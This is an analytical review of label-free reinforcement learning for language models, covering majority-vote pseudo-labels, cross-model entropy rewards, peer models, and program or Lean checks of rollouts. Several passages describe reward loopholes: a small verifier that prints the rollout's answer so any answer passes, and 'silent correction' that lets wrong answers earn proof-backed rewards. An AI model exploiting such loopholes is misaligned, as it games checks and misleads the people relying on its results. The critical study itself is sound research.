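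Llama fits neither explanation well. The group's vote was about twice as accurate as Llama's single answers from the start, so Llama had the most to learn, yet it improved by less than two points. A likely reason is that a model learns nothing from a correct label when none of its own rollouts match it.

When all four models voted on each answer, they scored 50.90 percent after shared training and 48.06 percent after separate training, which was slightly lower than before training. Yuan and colleagues show one problem on which the separately trained models settled on different answers and outvoted the right one, while the jointly trained models converged on it. However, the average gives each benchmark equal weight, and just five problems on AMC and one on AIME account for more than four fifths of the 2.84-point gap.

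These runs also can't show whether a shared vote prevents collapse, because majority voting didn't collapse on this small set either. Only the self-certainty reward failed badly, with Llama averaging 2.2 percent even at the best checkpoint.

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues paired a mathematics model with a coding model, both from the Qwen2.5 family, on 100 problems from each field. Each model alone struggled outside its speciality, while the pair improved steadily on the mixture. Distillation alone could explain gains in both models, since each is the stronger one on half of the problems.

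### Independent errors in the proof and in measurements

Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that pooling models leads to the right answer. They represent answers as points in a space. Each model's answers are assumed to form a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on the correct answer $g$ plus a bias $\epsilon_n$ that belongs to that model:

$$X_{n,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(g + \epsilon_n,\ \sigma_n^2)$$

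Here $X_{n,k}$ is answer number $k$ from model $n$, and $\sigma_n$ measures how widely that model's answers spread. The average over $N$ models then has the mean

$$g + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\epsilon_n$$

If the biases are independent and have a mean of zero, the second term vanishes as $N$ grows. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the most frequent answer is the correct one.

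The assumption rules out shared bias, which is the case that matters most. If every model shares a bias $b$ in addition to its own, the average approaches $g + b$, and adding models only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Even if the biases are independent, averaging four models only halves the typical bias. The argument also wrongly applies a result about averages to votes. Averages may follow a normal distribution, but the method counts individual answers, whose distribution can have several peaks. If half of the rollouts give 109 and half give 175, their average is 142, although no rollout gave that answer.

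Yuan and colleagues consider independence reasonable because the models come from different vendors and had different training data. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured error correlation among four larger models from four developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). The average correlation between two models was 0.47, where independence would give 0. Some of this may come from some questions being harder than others, but the proof doesn't account for that either.

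### Labels from a panel of outsiders

Liu also tested whether such a panel can label training data for a model outside it, using *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* instead of reinforcement learning. For each of 6,000 GSM8K questions, the policy writes eight solutions, a program keeps up to two whose final answer matches a target, and the policy trains to reproduce them. Depending on the run, the target is the correct answer, the policy's own majority answer, or the consensus of three outside models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B). The outside models supply only answers, so the policy always learns from its own reasoning.

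The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small policy (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) and a larger one (Qwen2.5-7B, a base model).

| Policy | Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| | Outside models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| | Answer key | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
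| | Outside models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| | Answer key | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, the small policy's gain from outside labels is most of its gain from an answer key and three times its gain from its own labels. On GSM8K, the source of the training questions, both kinds of model-made label lowered its accuracy. For the larger policy, outside labels have no advantage on MATH-500. Liu writes that outside labels match or beat the policy's own labels on every benchmark at this size, but in the reported numbers the policy's own labels do better on two of the three.

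Liu attributes the small policy's gain to errors that the outsiders don't share. In this account, a stronger policy already produces reliable labels by itself. Distillation explains the results at least as well. Two of the three outsiders are mathematics models with 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the small policy, and the benefit on MATH-500 disappears once the policy is as large as they are. Using labels from only the best outsider, or from a panel weaker than the policy, would help distinguish between the explanations, but Liu tried neither.

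The larger policy gained 4 points more on GSM8K from outside labels than from correct ones, so the accuracy of the labels isn't the only thing that affects these scores. Liu ran each condition once and treats differences of less than a point as noise. None of the labels, including the correct ones, made a difference for a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already solved 76 percent of MATH-500.

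The procedure also has no feedback loop, because the policy generates its solutions once and the labels don't change as it learns. The experiment shows that outside labels can be useful training data, but it doesn't test whether they keep a long reinforcement learning run from collapsing.

### Using another model's likelihood as the reward

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which excludes most of what people ask language models to write. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, drop the vote and measure how predictable a response is to another model, which they call the verifier. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a response to the prompt $x$, the *cross-model entropy* is

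$$\text{CME}_t = -\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the verifier's probability for that token given everything before it. The reward is the negative of this number, so likely tokens earn more. In one of their examples, a thoughtful answer averages 0.6 and an empty one 3.4. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 55 and 3 percent. The verifier writes nothing and only reads the response once.

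The verifier and the policy may split text into tokens differently. When one verifier token spans two policy tokens, the method divides its log-probability between them in proportion to the characters each covers. GRPO then compares the eight responses to a prompt position by position, which gives each token its own advantage. This comparison is crude because the fiftieth token of one response may be unrelated to the fiftieth token of another. Gorbett and Shirazi call this token-level version a heuristic.

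They trained small models, mostly with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, discarding the AI-rated responses that came with them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 other prompts, with ties counting as half a win. Each trained model beat the model it started from, with win rates from 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 71.4 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

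Gorbett and Shirazi also report that their method matches DPO, a standard way of training on human preferences, on a model called OLMo. In direct comparison, though, their version won only 44.0 percent of the time against the DPO version. The model they started from already won 40.8 percent. (The table's heading assigns the 40.8 to the DPO version, but the table's other rows and the stated improvement of 3.2 points only make sense the other way round.)

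The most useful experiment uses Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy throughout and compares eight verifiers. One verifier has random weights, so its preferences carry no information about language. The table also includes the untrained policy and a run that rewards the policy's own confidence.

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the untrained policy | Win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
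| No training | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| The policy's own confidence | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Verifier with random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own verifier | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it, the largest verifier | 70.0 | 34.0 |

The benefit of a second model seems clearer when the trained policy is compared with the instruction-tuned model than with the untrained policy. Against the instruction-tuned model, which is harder to beat, the random verifier adds nothing, the policy's own original weights add 2 points and the large Gemma model adds 11. Against the untrained policy, the random verifier alone raises the win rate to 55.8 percent, and the policy's own original weights account for 13 of the 20 points above 50 percent. An untrained base model is evidently so easy to beat that a nearly meaningless reward is enough.

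This is distillation, and Gorbett and Shirazi say so themselves. Win rates generally rise with the verifier's ability, and the mathematics points the same way. When the reward is the log-probability of a whole response, its average under the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log q(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The second term pulls the policy towards the verifier. The first rewards lower entropy, so the policy would score highest by always giving the verifier's single most likely response. The pressure to narrow the output is therefore the same as with confidence rewards, except that another model decides where it leads. Dividing by length creates a further risk, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

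Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a policy could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto its preferred responses. They saw neither, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts. They also write that a KL penalty limits the drift, but its coefficient in their listed settings is zero. Their evaluation might also miss a change in style, because the judges may favour the polished style of an instruction-tuned verifier.

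Likelihood is also a weak test of truth. Asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answers Canberra and stops. After training with cross-model entropy, it adds the false claims that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. In mathematics, a wrong result can have little effect on the average negative log-probability per token. If a wrong final number takes up 3 of a solution's 300 tokens and the verifier assigns each of the 3 a probability of 0.1 percent, they raise the average by only 0.07.

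### Copies with different roles

Running a second model takes memory and requires having one. Several methods instead use one model in two roles. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) create the difference by briefly damaging a copy of the policy:

1. The policy, in the role of *anchor*, produces 16 rollouts.
2. A copy takes one training step that makes the anchor's most confident tokens less likely. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 4.6 at 99 percent and 0.7 at 50 percent.
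3. This copy, the *explorer*, produces 16 rollouts on the same prompt and is then discarded.
4. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two frequencies, as in Self-Harmony.

Rollouts that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and those that match only the anchor's majority answer receive 0.5. The policy also trains on the explorer's rollouts once more than half of the anchor's rollouts typically agree.

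The explorer is useful if unlearning weakens wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose the wrong answer, 109, falls from 60 percent of the anchor's rollouts to 15 percent of the explorer's, while the right answer, 142, stays at 25 percent. The harmonic means are 0.24 and 0.25, so the rule narrowly favors 142. But unlearning weakens whatever answer the anchor is confident about. If 142 had fallen from 60 to 15 percent and 109 had stayed at 25, the same rule would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Du and colleagues prove that their rule finds the right answer when a wrong one is popular, but the proof assumes that unlearning weakens the right answer much less.

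The unlearning step is also sensitive to the learning rate. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 79.2 percent on MATH-500 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, but only 67.3 percent with 10⁻⁶.

After two passes over DAPO-14k, all three models tested had a higher average score with Dual Consensus than with the other label-free methods. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the averages over eight benchmarks were 50.9 percent with Dual Consensus, 50.2 with TTRL, 50.2 with Co-rewarding-I and 53.5 with an answer key. TTRL and Co-rewarding-I did not cause the damage here that Zhang and colleagues saw on the same questions, which is another sign that collapse depends heavily on the settings.

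Little of the gain comes from the second view. The full method averages 56.3 percent on five benchmarks. Taking the label from the anchor's majority alone gives 56.0, so the harmonic mean adds 0.3 points. Removing the partial reward lowers the average by 0.9 points, and always training on the explorer's rollouts lowers it by 2.9. The rules for using the rollouts therefore seem to matter more than the label the rollouts produce. The 2.9-point figure may be unreliable, because four of that run's five scores are identical to those from a different experiment.

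Giving a copy of the model a different prompt is a milder change than giving it different weights. Self-Harmony prompts the policy both to solve questions and to rewrite them. In the self-distillation method of Gkountouras and colleagues, a frozen copy is shown a worked solution that reached the model's own majority-vote answer, while the policy sees only the question. On held-out benchmarks, this method matched reinforcement learning that used an answer key for the same training questions. The experiment used no stronger model, so distillation from one can't explain the result.

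Prompting copies of a model differently can keep them from sharing mistakes that depend on how the model approaches a question. Asking the model to reread the question before answering might catch a rollout that stops at 109, and asking for a different method might avoid an arithmetic slip. No prompt can supply a fact or technique that the weights lack, and a misconception that affects every approach will produce the same wrong answer in every role. Du and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for unlearning, where a strong enough bias leads the anchor and explorer to agree on the wrong answer and training reinforces it.

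As a rough guide, Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. Most of the reduction came from using different weights at all, and changing developers added less. Liu didn't test different prompts for the same weights. They would presumably lower the correlation somewhat compared with plain resampling, but that reduction is easier to lose because both roles share their weights.

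### What peers can pass on

In all of these methods except cross-model entropy, the second view contributes an answer, but models that train side by side could share more. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of exchange. The rewards come from an answer key, so the method isn't label-free, but the comparison isolates the effect of what the models exchange from the effect of wrong labels.

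| What the peer shares | How the learner uses it | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| All its rollouts | Trains on them together with its own | About as much as one more set of rollouts |
| Its rewards | Measures its own rollouts against the average of both models | None |
| One correct solution | Imitates it, but only if all its own rollouts failed | 0.65 percent of a set of rollouts |

The models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on MATH. Sharing all rollouts lowered their average accuracy compared with training each alone. GRPO is meant to train a model on responses it might have written itself, but the learner may be very unlikely to produce its peer's responses. Without a correction for this mismatch, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 58 percent instead of 69. Sharing rewards was safe and helped slightly.

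Sharing single solutions worked best. Training alone raised accuracy on MATH by 16.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 21.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while training with shared solutions raised it by 17.9 and 25.3. Sharing helps on exactly the questions where the learner would learn nothing from a correct label alone. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its peer's correct solutions only after training it alone, accuracy ended 7 to 8 points below training alone.

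Neither model is clearly stronger. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 64.8 percent and Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 65.4 percent, while 73.8 percent were solved by at least one of them. The fact that both improved is therefore better evidence for complementary abilities than anything in Liu's experiment with outside labels, although the one-point difference for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is small and comes from a single run. Less similar models sometimes gained much more. On several question sets, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Ministral-3B-Instruct scored 10 to 30 points higher when trained as a pair than when trained separately. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the grader rejects correct answers in the wrong format and a peer's solution also shows the right format.

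The answer key makes copying safe. On the same 500 problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base alone was right on 9.0 percent, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B alone was right on 8.4 percent. If Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B copied its peer on all of these problems, it would gain 45 correct solutions and lose 42. Without a key, comparing answers still shows where the models disagree, but deciding which model should learn from the other requires other evidence, such as self-consistency.

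## Checking worded solutions against executed programs

When two solutions disagree because one contains an arithmetic slip, running a program can settle the disagreement without an answer key. The continued fraction takes two lines of Python, `x = 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + Fraction(1, 3)))` and `print(x.numerator + x.denominator)`, which use exact fractions and return 142 every time. But a model has to write those lines. If it misreads the question as asking for m instead of m + n, it will print only the numerator, 109, and running the program again won't reveal the mistake. The program therefore checks the calculation independently, but the interpretation of the problem still comes from a model.

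Two methods introduced this division of labour between a model that writes code and an interpreter that runs it. *PAL* (program-aided language models, 2022) prompts a model to pair each step of its reasoning with code. "Roger started with 5 tennis balls" becomes `tennis_balls = 5`, and two cans of three balls become `bought_balls = 2 * 3`. The interpreter then computes the answer. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported an average gain of about 12 percent over reasoning in words on eight sets of word problems and financial questions.

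Programs seem to have lost their advantage on easy problems, since newer models rarely make mistakes in grade-school arithmetic. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand grade-school problems with changed names and numbers. The model solved 96.6 percent in words, 95.5 percent with a single program, and 95.0 percent when it wrote and ran code one step at a time. One problem asks how many hours a man spends writing to three pen pals. In all eight attempts at the original version, the step-by-step code gave 6 instead of 3, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote. The worded solutions and the single programs gave 3 every time, so comparing either with the step-by-step code would have exposed the mistake.

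### Giving verified rollouts more votes

Liao and colleagues build such a comparison into TTRL, which trains on the majority answer. Their method, T³RL, works as follows:

1. The policy produces 64 rollouts on a question.
2. For each rollout, a second model, the *verifier*, reads the question and the rollout and writes a short Python program.
3. An interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as verified.
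4. Each unverified rollout casts one vote and each verified rollout casts $\omega$ votes. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
5. The policy trains with GRPO on 32 of the rollouts, which earn 1 for matching the pseudo-label, whether or not they were verified.

If $a_i$ is the answer of rollout $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 for a verified rollout and 0 otherwise, the pseudo-label is

$$\tilde a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{64} \left[1 + (\omega - 1)\,v_i\right]\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

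Suppose six of ten rollouts share a wrong answer that no program confirms, while programs confirm three of the four correct ones.

| Answer | Rollouts | Verified | Votes with $\omega = 1$ | Votes with $\omega = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

If the policy trains on all ten, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. An ordinary majority vote would have given the correct rollouts −1.22 and the wrong ones +0.82. Any weight above 5/3 would have changed the winner here.

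Liao and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 5. A weight of 10 did about as well, and 2 came within 0.4 points. Dropping unverified rollouts was less reliable. A large weight magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If six rollouts are correct but unverified, and a faulty program confirms one of four that share a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins 8 votes to 6 at a weight of 5 but loses 6 to 5 at a weight of 2.

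### Results and ablations

The table shows accuracy in percent with TTRL and then with T³RL. As in TTRL, the models train on the benchmark questions themselves.

| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
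| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

T³RL scores higher in all 15 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance, but the individual gains are small. A five-point gain on AIME 2024 is one and a half problems out of 30. The first model's gain of 1.6 points on MATH-500 is well below the standard deviations Liao and colleagues report, 3.8 points for TTRL and 3.2 for T³RL. The gain is only 0.2 points on the two easiest levels of MATH-500, because the majority answer is usually right already, and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the other three levels.

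The ablations on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show how much of the gain comes from running code.

| Verifier | Without running code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| None (TTRL) | 15.8 | – |
| The policy itself | – | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| A coding model with 7 billion parameters | 20.0 | 21.7 |

With the smaller coding model as verifier, half of the five-point gain comes from a second model reading the rollouts, before any program runs. The larger verifier without an interpreter does nearly as well as the smaller one with an interpreter. On AMC and MATH-500, the larger verifier adds only about half a point.

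Liao and colleagues argue that none of the improvement is distillation of mathematical knowledge, since the outside verifier, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solves only 1.7 percent of AIME by itself. Their evidence is good for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, which reach 16.9 and 39.8 percent when they check their own rollouts, almost as much as with the outside verifier. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gains only 0.9 points by checking its own rollouts, compared with 5.0 with the outside verifier. Its headline result therefore depends on a separate model, perhaps because a mathematics model writes poor code.

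Letting the policy call the interpreter during its own rollouts, and voting on the results, lowered accuracy. Liao and colleagues suggest that this mixes coding errors with reasoning errors. Running the program outside the rollout also takes little compute. Each run takes about 49 milliseconds, and T³RL with 16 rollouts reached 20.0 percent on AIME with 60 percent fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 rollouts.

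The largest gain came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. The verifier writes each statement as a constraint: A is a knight exactly if B is not, and B is a knight exactly if the two differ. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, finds that A is a knave and B is a knight. On new puzzles, a small Qwen model scored 52.1 percent before training, 48.6 percent after TTRL and 78.5 percent after T³RL. These puzzles suit the method unusually well because their sentences translate into constraints almost word for word.

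### Programs that follow the rollout

The verifier is prompted to recompute the answer from the question and to use the rollout only as a hint. The published figures suggest that it takes much of the solution from the rollout. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B verified 51.5 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct rollouts, far more than a model that solves 1.7 percent of AIME could confirm independently.

The verifier also follows wrong rollouts. Its verdicts were right 73.2 percent of the time. If 16 percent of the rollouts are correct, roughly TTRL's accuracy on AIME, it must have verified about 23 percent of the wrong ones, and rejecting every rollout would have been right 84 percent of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an independently written program that went wrong would seldom produce the same wrong answer as the rollout. If each verified rollout counts as 5 votes, a correct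 rollout carries 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one 1.9. A wrong answer therefore still wins if it has more than about 1.6 times as many rollouts as the correct one, even if false confirmations fall evenly on all wrong answers.

Copying is worst in very small verifiers. A verifier with half a billion parameters often wrote some reasoning in the comments and then printed the rollout's answer, so the program would confirm any answer. Other programs it wrote would not run. A policy of the same size averaged 14.3 percent on the three benchmarks when trained with this verifier, compared with 15.7 percent when trained with TTRL.

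The source of the program determines which mistakes it can catch.

| Mistake or difficulty | Program transcribes the rollout | Program comes from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Caught | Caught |
| Correct working, then 0 in the box | Caught | Caught |
| Stops at 109 instead of 142 | Missed | Caught, unless the program stops there too |
| The verifier cannot solve the problem | Can still check the steps | No useful check |

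Even a sensible program can give the wrong verdict on a solution. *T1* (2025) uses code to choose among finished solutions. In one example, a program catches a solution that computes 37 × 2 as 374, an error that a verifier without code had missed. In another, a program rejects a correct solution because it compares two formulas by their form, and the formulas are equivalent but written differently.

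The policy could avoid the copying by writing some solutions in words and others as programs, without seeing one while writing the other. The majority answer from each format could then serve as the label for the other. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification* (2024) combines the two formats to select answers from a finished model. Exchanging majority answers between formats appears to be untested as a label-free reward for mathematics. It would need a model that can solve the problems in both formats, so Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B would be of little use on AIME.

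The closest method tested so far is for programming. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains on 5,000 coding problems without reference solutions, and bases rewards on the results of running generated solutions against generated tests. Training improves both solution writing and test writing, but a solution and its tests can still rest on the same misunderstanding of the task.

### The same misreading in both views

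*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials on engineering calculations in which a model checked its own program, submitted it, and failed an independent test. In 71 of them (28.5 percent), the program and the model's reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected test results. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often shared errors occur overall.

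Kutakh's flower-bed problem shows how hard such cases are to judge. The bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and Pat must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She has 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The model answered about $162 in every format and every attempt, which follows from allowing 2.5 feet for each flower and its gap, for a total of 44 flowers. The answer key gives $342, which follows from allowing only 1.5 feet per flower, for a total of 74. Kutakh concedes that the problem may be ambiguous, and the model's reading is arguably the more natural one. Running a program cannot settle which reading is correct, because the interpreter only executes the reading it is given.

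A model that rechecks its own work without code also tends to miss its misunderstandings of the problem. In *Discover and Prove* (2026), self-checking reduced minor computational errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four, but did little to correct misunderstandings of combinatorics problems.

### Formal statements instead of programs

The proof assistant Lean offers a stricter check because it accepts a proof of a formally stated theorem only if every step follows. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use Lean to check the majority answer among eight rollouts from the policy. A separate pipeline turns the question and that answer into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. If a proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1. JURY-RL needs one check per question, whereas T³RL writes a program for every rollout.

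A failed attempt is harder to use, because the answer may be right even though the translation or the search for a proof went wrong. JURY-RL then gives the majority answer a small penalty and favours whichever of the other answers has the most support. In the ten-rollout example, if no proof is found for the answer of the six wrong rollouts, they get −0.0024 and the four correct ones get +0.0036. GRPO rescales these rewards to −0.82 and +1.22, the same values as if the correct answer were known. If the six were right and the proof attempt failed, training would push the policy away from the right answer just as strongly.

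The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Policy | Majority vote | Reworded questions (Co-rewarding-I) | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

One of the ablations casts doubt on differences of this size. It rewards the majority answer even when the proof fails, so under the paper's formula that answer always earns 1, just as in plain majority voting. Yet the ablation averaged 28.3 percent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which is 4.4 and 7.3 points below majority voting. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. Unless the runs differed in some unreported way, the gaps instead show how far two runs of majority voting can diverge, and both exceed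 JURY-RL's lead over majority voting.

The answers this pipeline accepted were correct 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model acting as judge. Lean does not accept proofs of false statements, so the wrong answers must have got through because the formal statement differed from the question. In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as the main risk in their own system, which needs no training. It solves every problem in AIME 2025 and 2026, and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters. They call the result a "soft certificate" because a language model has to judge whether each Lean statement matches the original problem.

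Mistranslation is common in harder mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found some change of meaning in 19 percent of formal statements in a pilot on graduate-level analysis. For example, the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum becomes false if the formal version leaves out "nonempty".

For a reward, the most harmful mistranslation is what *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction", in which an invalid claim is translated into a true formal statement. A wrong answer could then earn a reward backed by a valid proof. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, misrepresented incorrect steps, which the check is meant to catch, far more often than correct ones (22 of 117 versus 18 of 1,038). In 12 cases the translator had repaired a student's small error because the Lean code would not compile otherwise.

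*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains the translator without labels. It rewards formal statements that Lean can parse and that a language model considers consistent with the original, so the reward still depends partly on a model's reading of the problem. Training on 859 unlabelled examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one benchmark from 4.0 to 26.2 percent.

### Proofs without a final answer

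Voting and T³RL both need a final answer to compare, and most proofs don't have one. A program can test a theorem on many cases but usually can't prove it for all of them. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps of a proof instead. A model writes each step in words and in Lean, without seeing Lean's output. Steps before the first failure in Lean are labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. The resulting 10,634 proofs are used to train a verifier that reads only the words. It labelled every step correctly in 74.7 percent of held-out proofs, up from 48.2 percent before training.

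A Lean failure often comes from a problem with the code rather than the mathematics. When another model reviewed 47 proofs with a failing step, it found no mathematical error in 20 of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore discarded proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the formalisation. Even in the two largest classes they kept as mathematical errors, the reviewing model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

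## Why a separate source of labels delays collapse

On many questions, a reworded prompt, a teacher copy or another model supplies the same label as the policy's own vote, so the rewards don't change. These sources can still change how a long run ends. When the labels come from the policy's own vote, each update affects the next vote, so an answer that takes the lead by accident tends to gain more votes. A label from a separate source breaks this loop or slows it down.

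### One question with two answers

In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues model the loop with one question and two possible answers. Suppose the policy answers the continued fraction question correctly (142) with probability $p$ and otherwise answers 0. Its preference is easiest to follow as log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when both answers are equally likely.

If the label is 142 and the group is large, a share $p$ of the rollouts earns the reward. GRPO gives each of these an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rewarding a 142 raises the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, and penalising a 0 raises them in proportion to $p$. The average over the group is

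$$p(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\,p\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With step size $\eta$, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, one update is therefore

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell \pm \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

with a plus if the label is 142 and a minus if it is 0. The source of the label affects only the sign. Under majority voting, the sign is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so whichever answer passes one half heads for certainty. A frozen teacher's sign never changes. A slow teacher's sign changes only after the teacher itself has crossed one half.

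A teacher copy starts out identical to the policy, so its labels make a difference only once the policy's accuracy has crossed 50 percent and the teacher's hasn't. The table shows the percentage of the policy's answers that are correct in two such cases, with a large step size of 1. In the first, the policy has fallen to 45 percent correct while the teacher's more likely answer is still 142. In the second, the policy has risen to 55 percent while the teacher's more likely answer is still 0.

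| Step | Slipped, own vote | Slipped, teacher's label | Improved, own vote | Improved, teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 33 | 57 | 67 | 43 |
| 2 | 24 | 69 | 76 | 31 |
| 3 | 17 | 78 | 83 | 22 |
| 5 | 9 | 88 | 91 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 96 | 97 | 4 |

The teacher's labels undo the policy's new mistakes and its improvements equally fast, so they help only if the policy is more likely to lose correct answers than to find new ones. That is plausible late in a run that is about to collapse, but not at the start.

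Two models that label each other follow the same update, except that the sign of each model's update depends on the other's vote. If one model gives the correct answer 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, they move to 60 and 52 percent after one step and to 71 and 64 after two. If they start at 60 and 30 percent, they move to 48 and 40, then to 36 and 29. On average, the correct answer wins if the two starting percentages add up to more than 100. So a peer can correct a model that leans towards a wrong answer, but it can also make a model that was right worse. The same rule applies to two wordings of a question if the policy's answers to each change separately, which is unlikely because both wordings share the same weights.

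### What carries a policy across one half

One cause is chance. *PowerFlow* (2026) gives another proof that majority voting locks in the answer that leads at the start, but the proof replaces each vote with its average outcome. Real votes use small groups, so their results can differ from the average. If the policy gives 142 with a probability of 45 percent, seven rollouts still have a 39 percent chance of producing a majority for it, and that vote pushes the probability of 142 back towards one half.

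Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such luck changes the winner. When two answers lead the rest by a clear margin, the chance that the runner-up wins depends on the initial gap in log-odds between them divided by the square root of the step size. In their example, with ten options and eight rollouts per vote, the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. A step size one quarter as large would double the gap relative to the noise and cut this to about 15 percent. The last change of leader usually comes long before either answer approaches certainty. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and continued some runs for 300 steps. Once an answer reached a probability of 95 percent, which happened on 1,792 questions, no other answer overtook it.

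Smaller steps therefore make the outcome more predictable but no more likely to be correct. A label from a separate source can change the outcome, but only if it arrives before the outcome is settled.

The other cause is training on other questions. In *Co-rewarding*, a run on DAPO-14k covers each question only about three times, so no question gets ten updates, and most of the change in the policy's answer to a question must come from training on the others. Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect among the answer options of a single question. Because the options share weights, lowering the probability of a less likely option also shifts the balance between the two most likely ones. A formula that ignored this effect predicted which option would win so badly that they had to increase its step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

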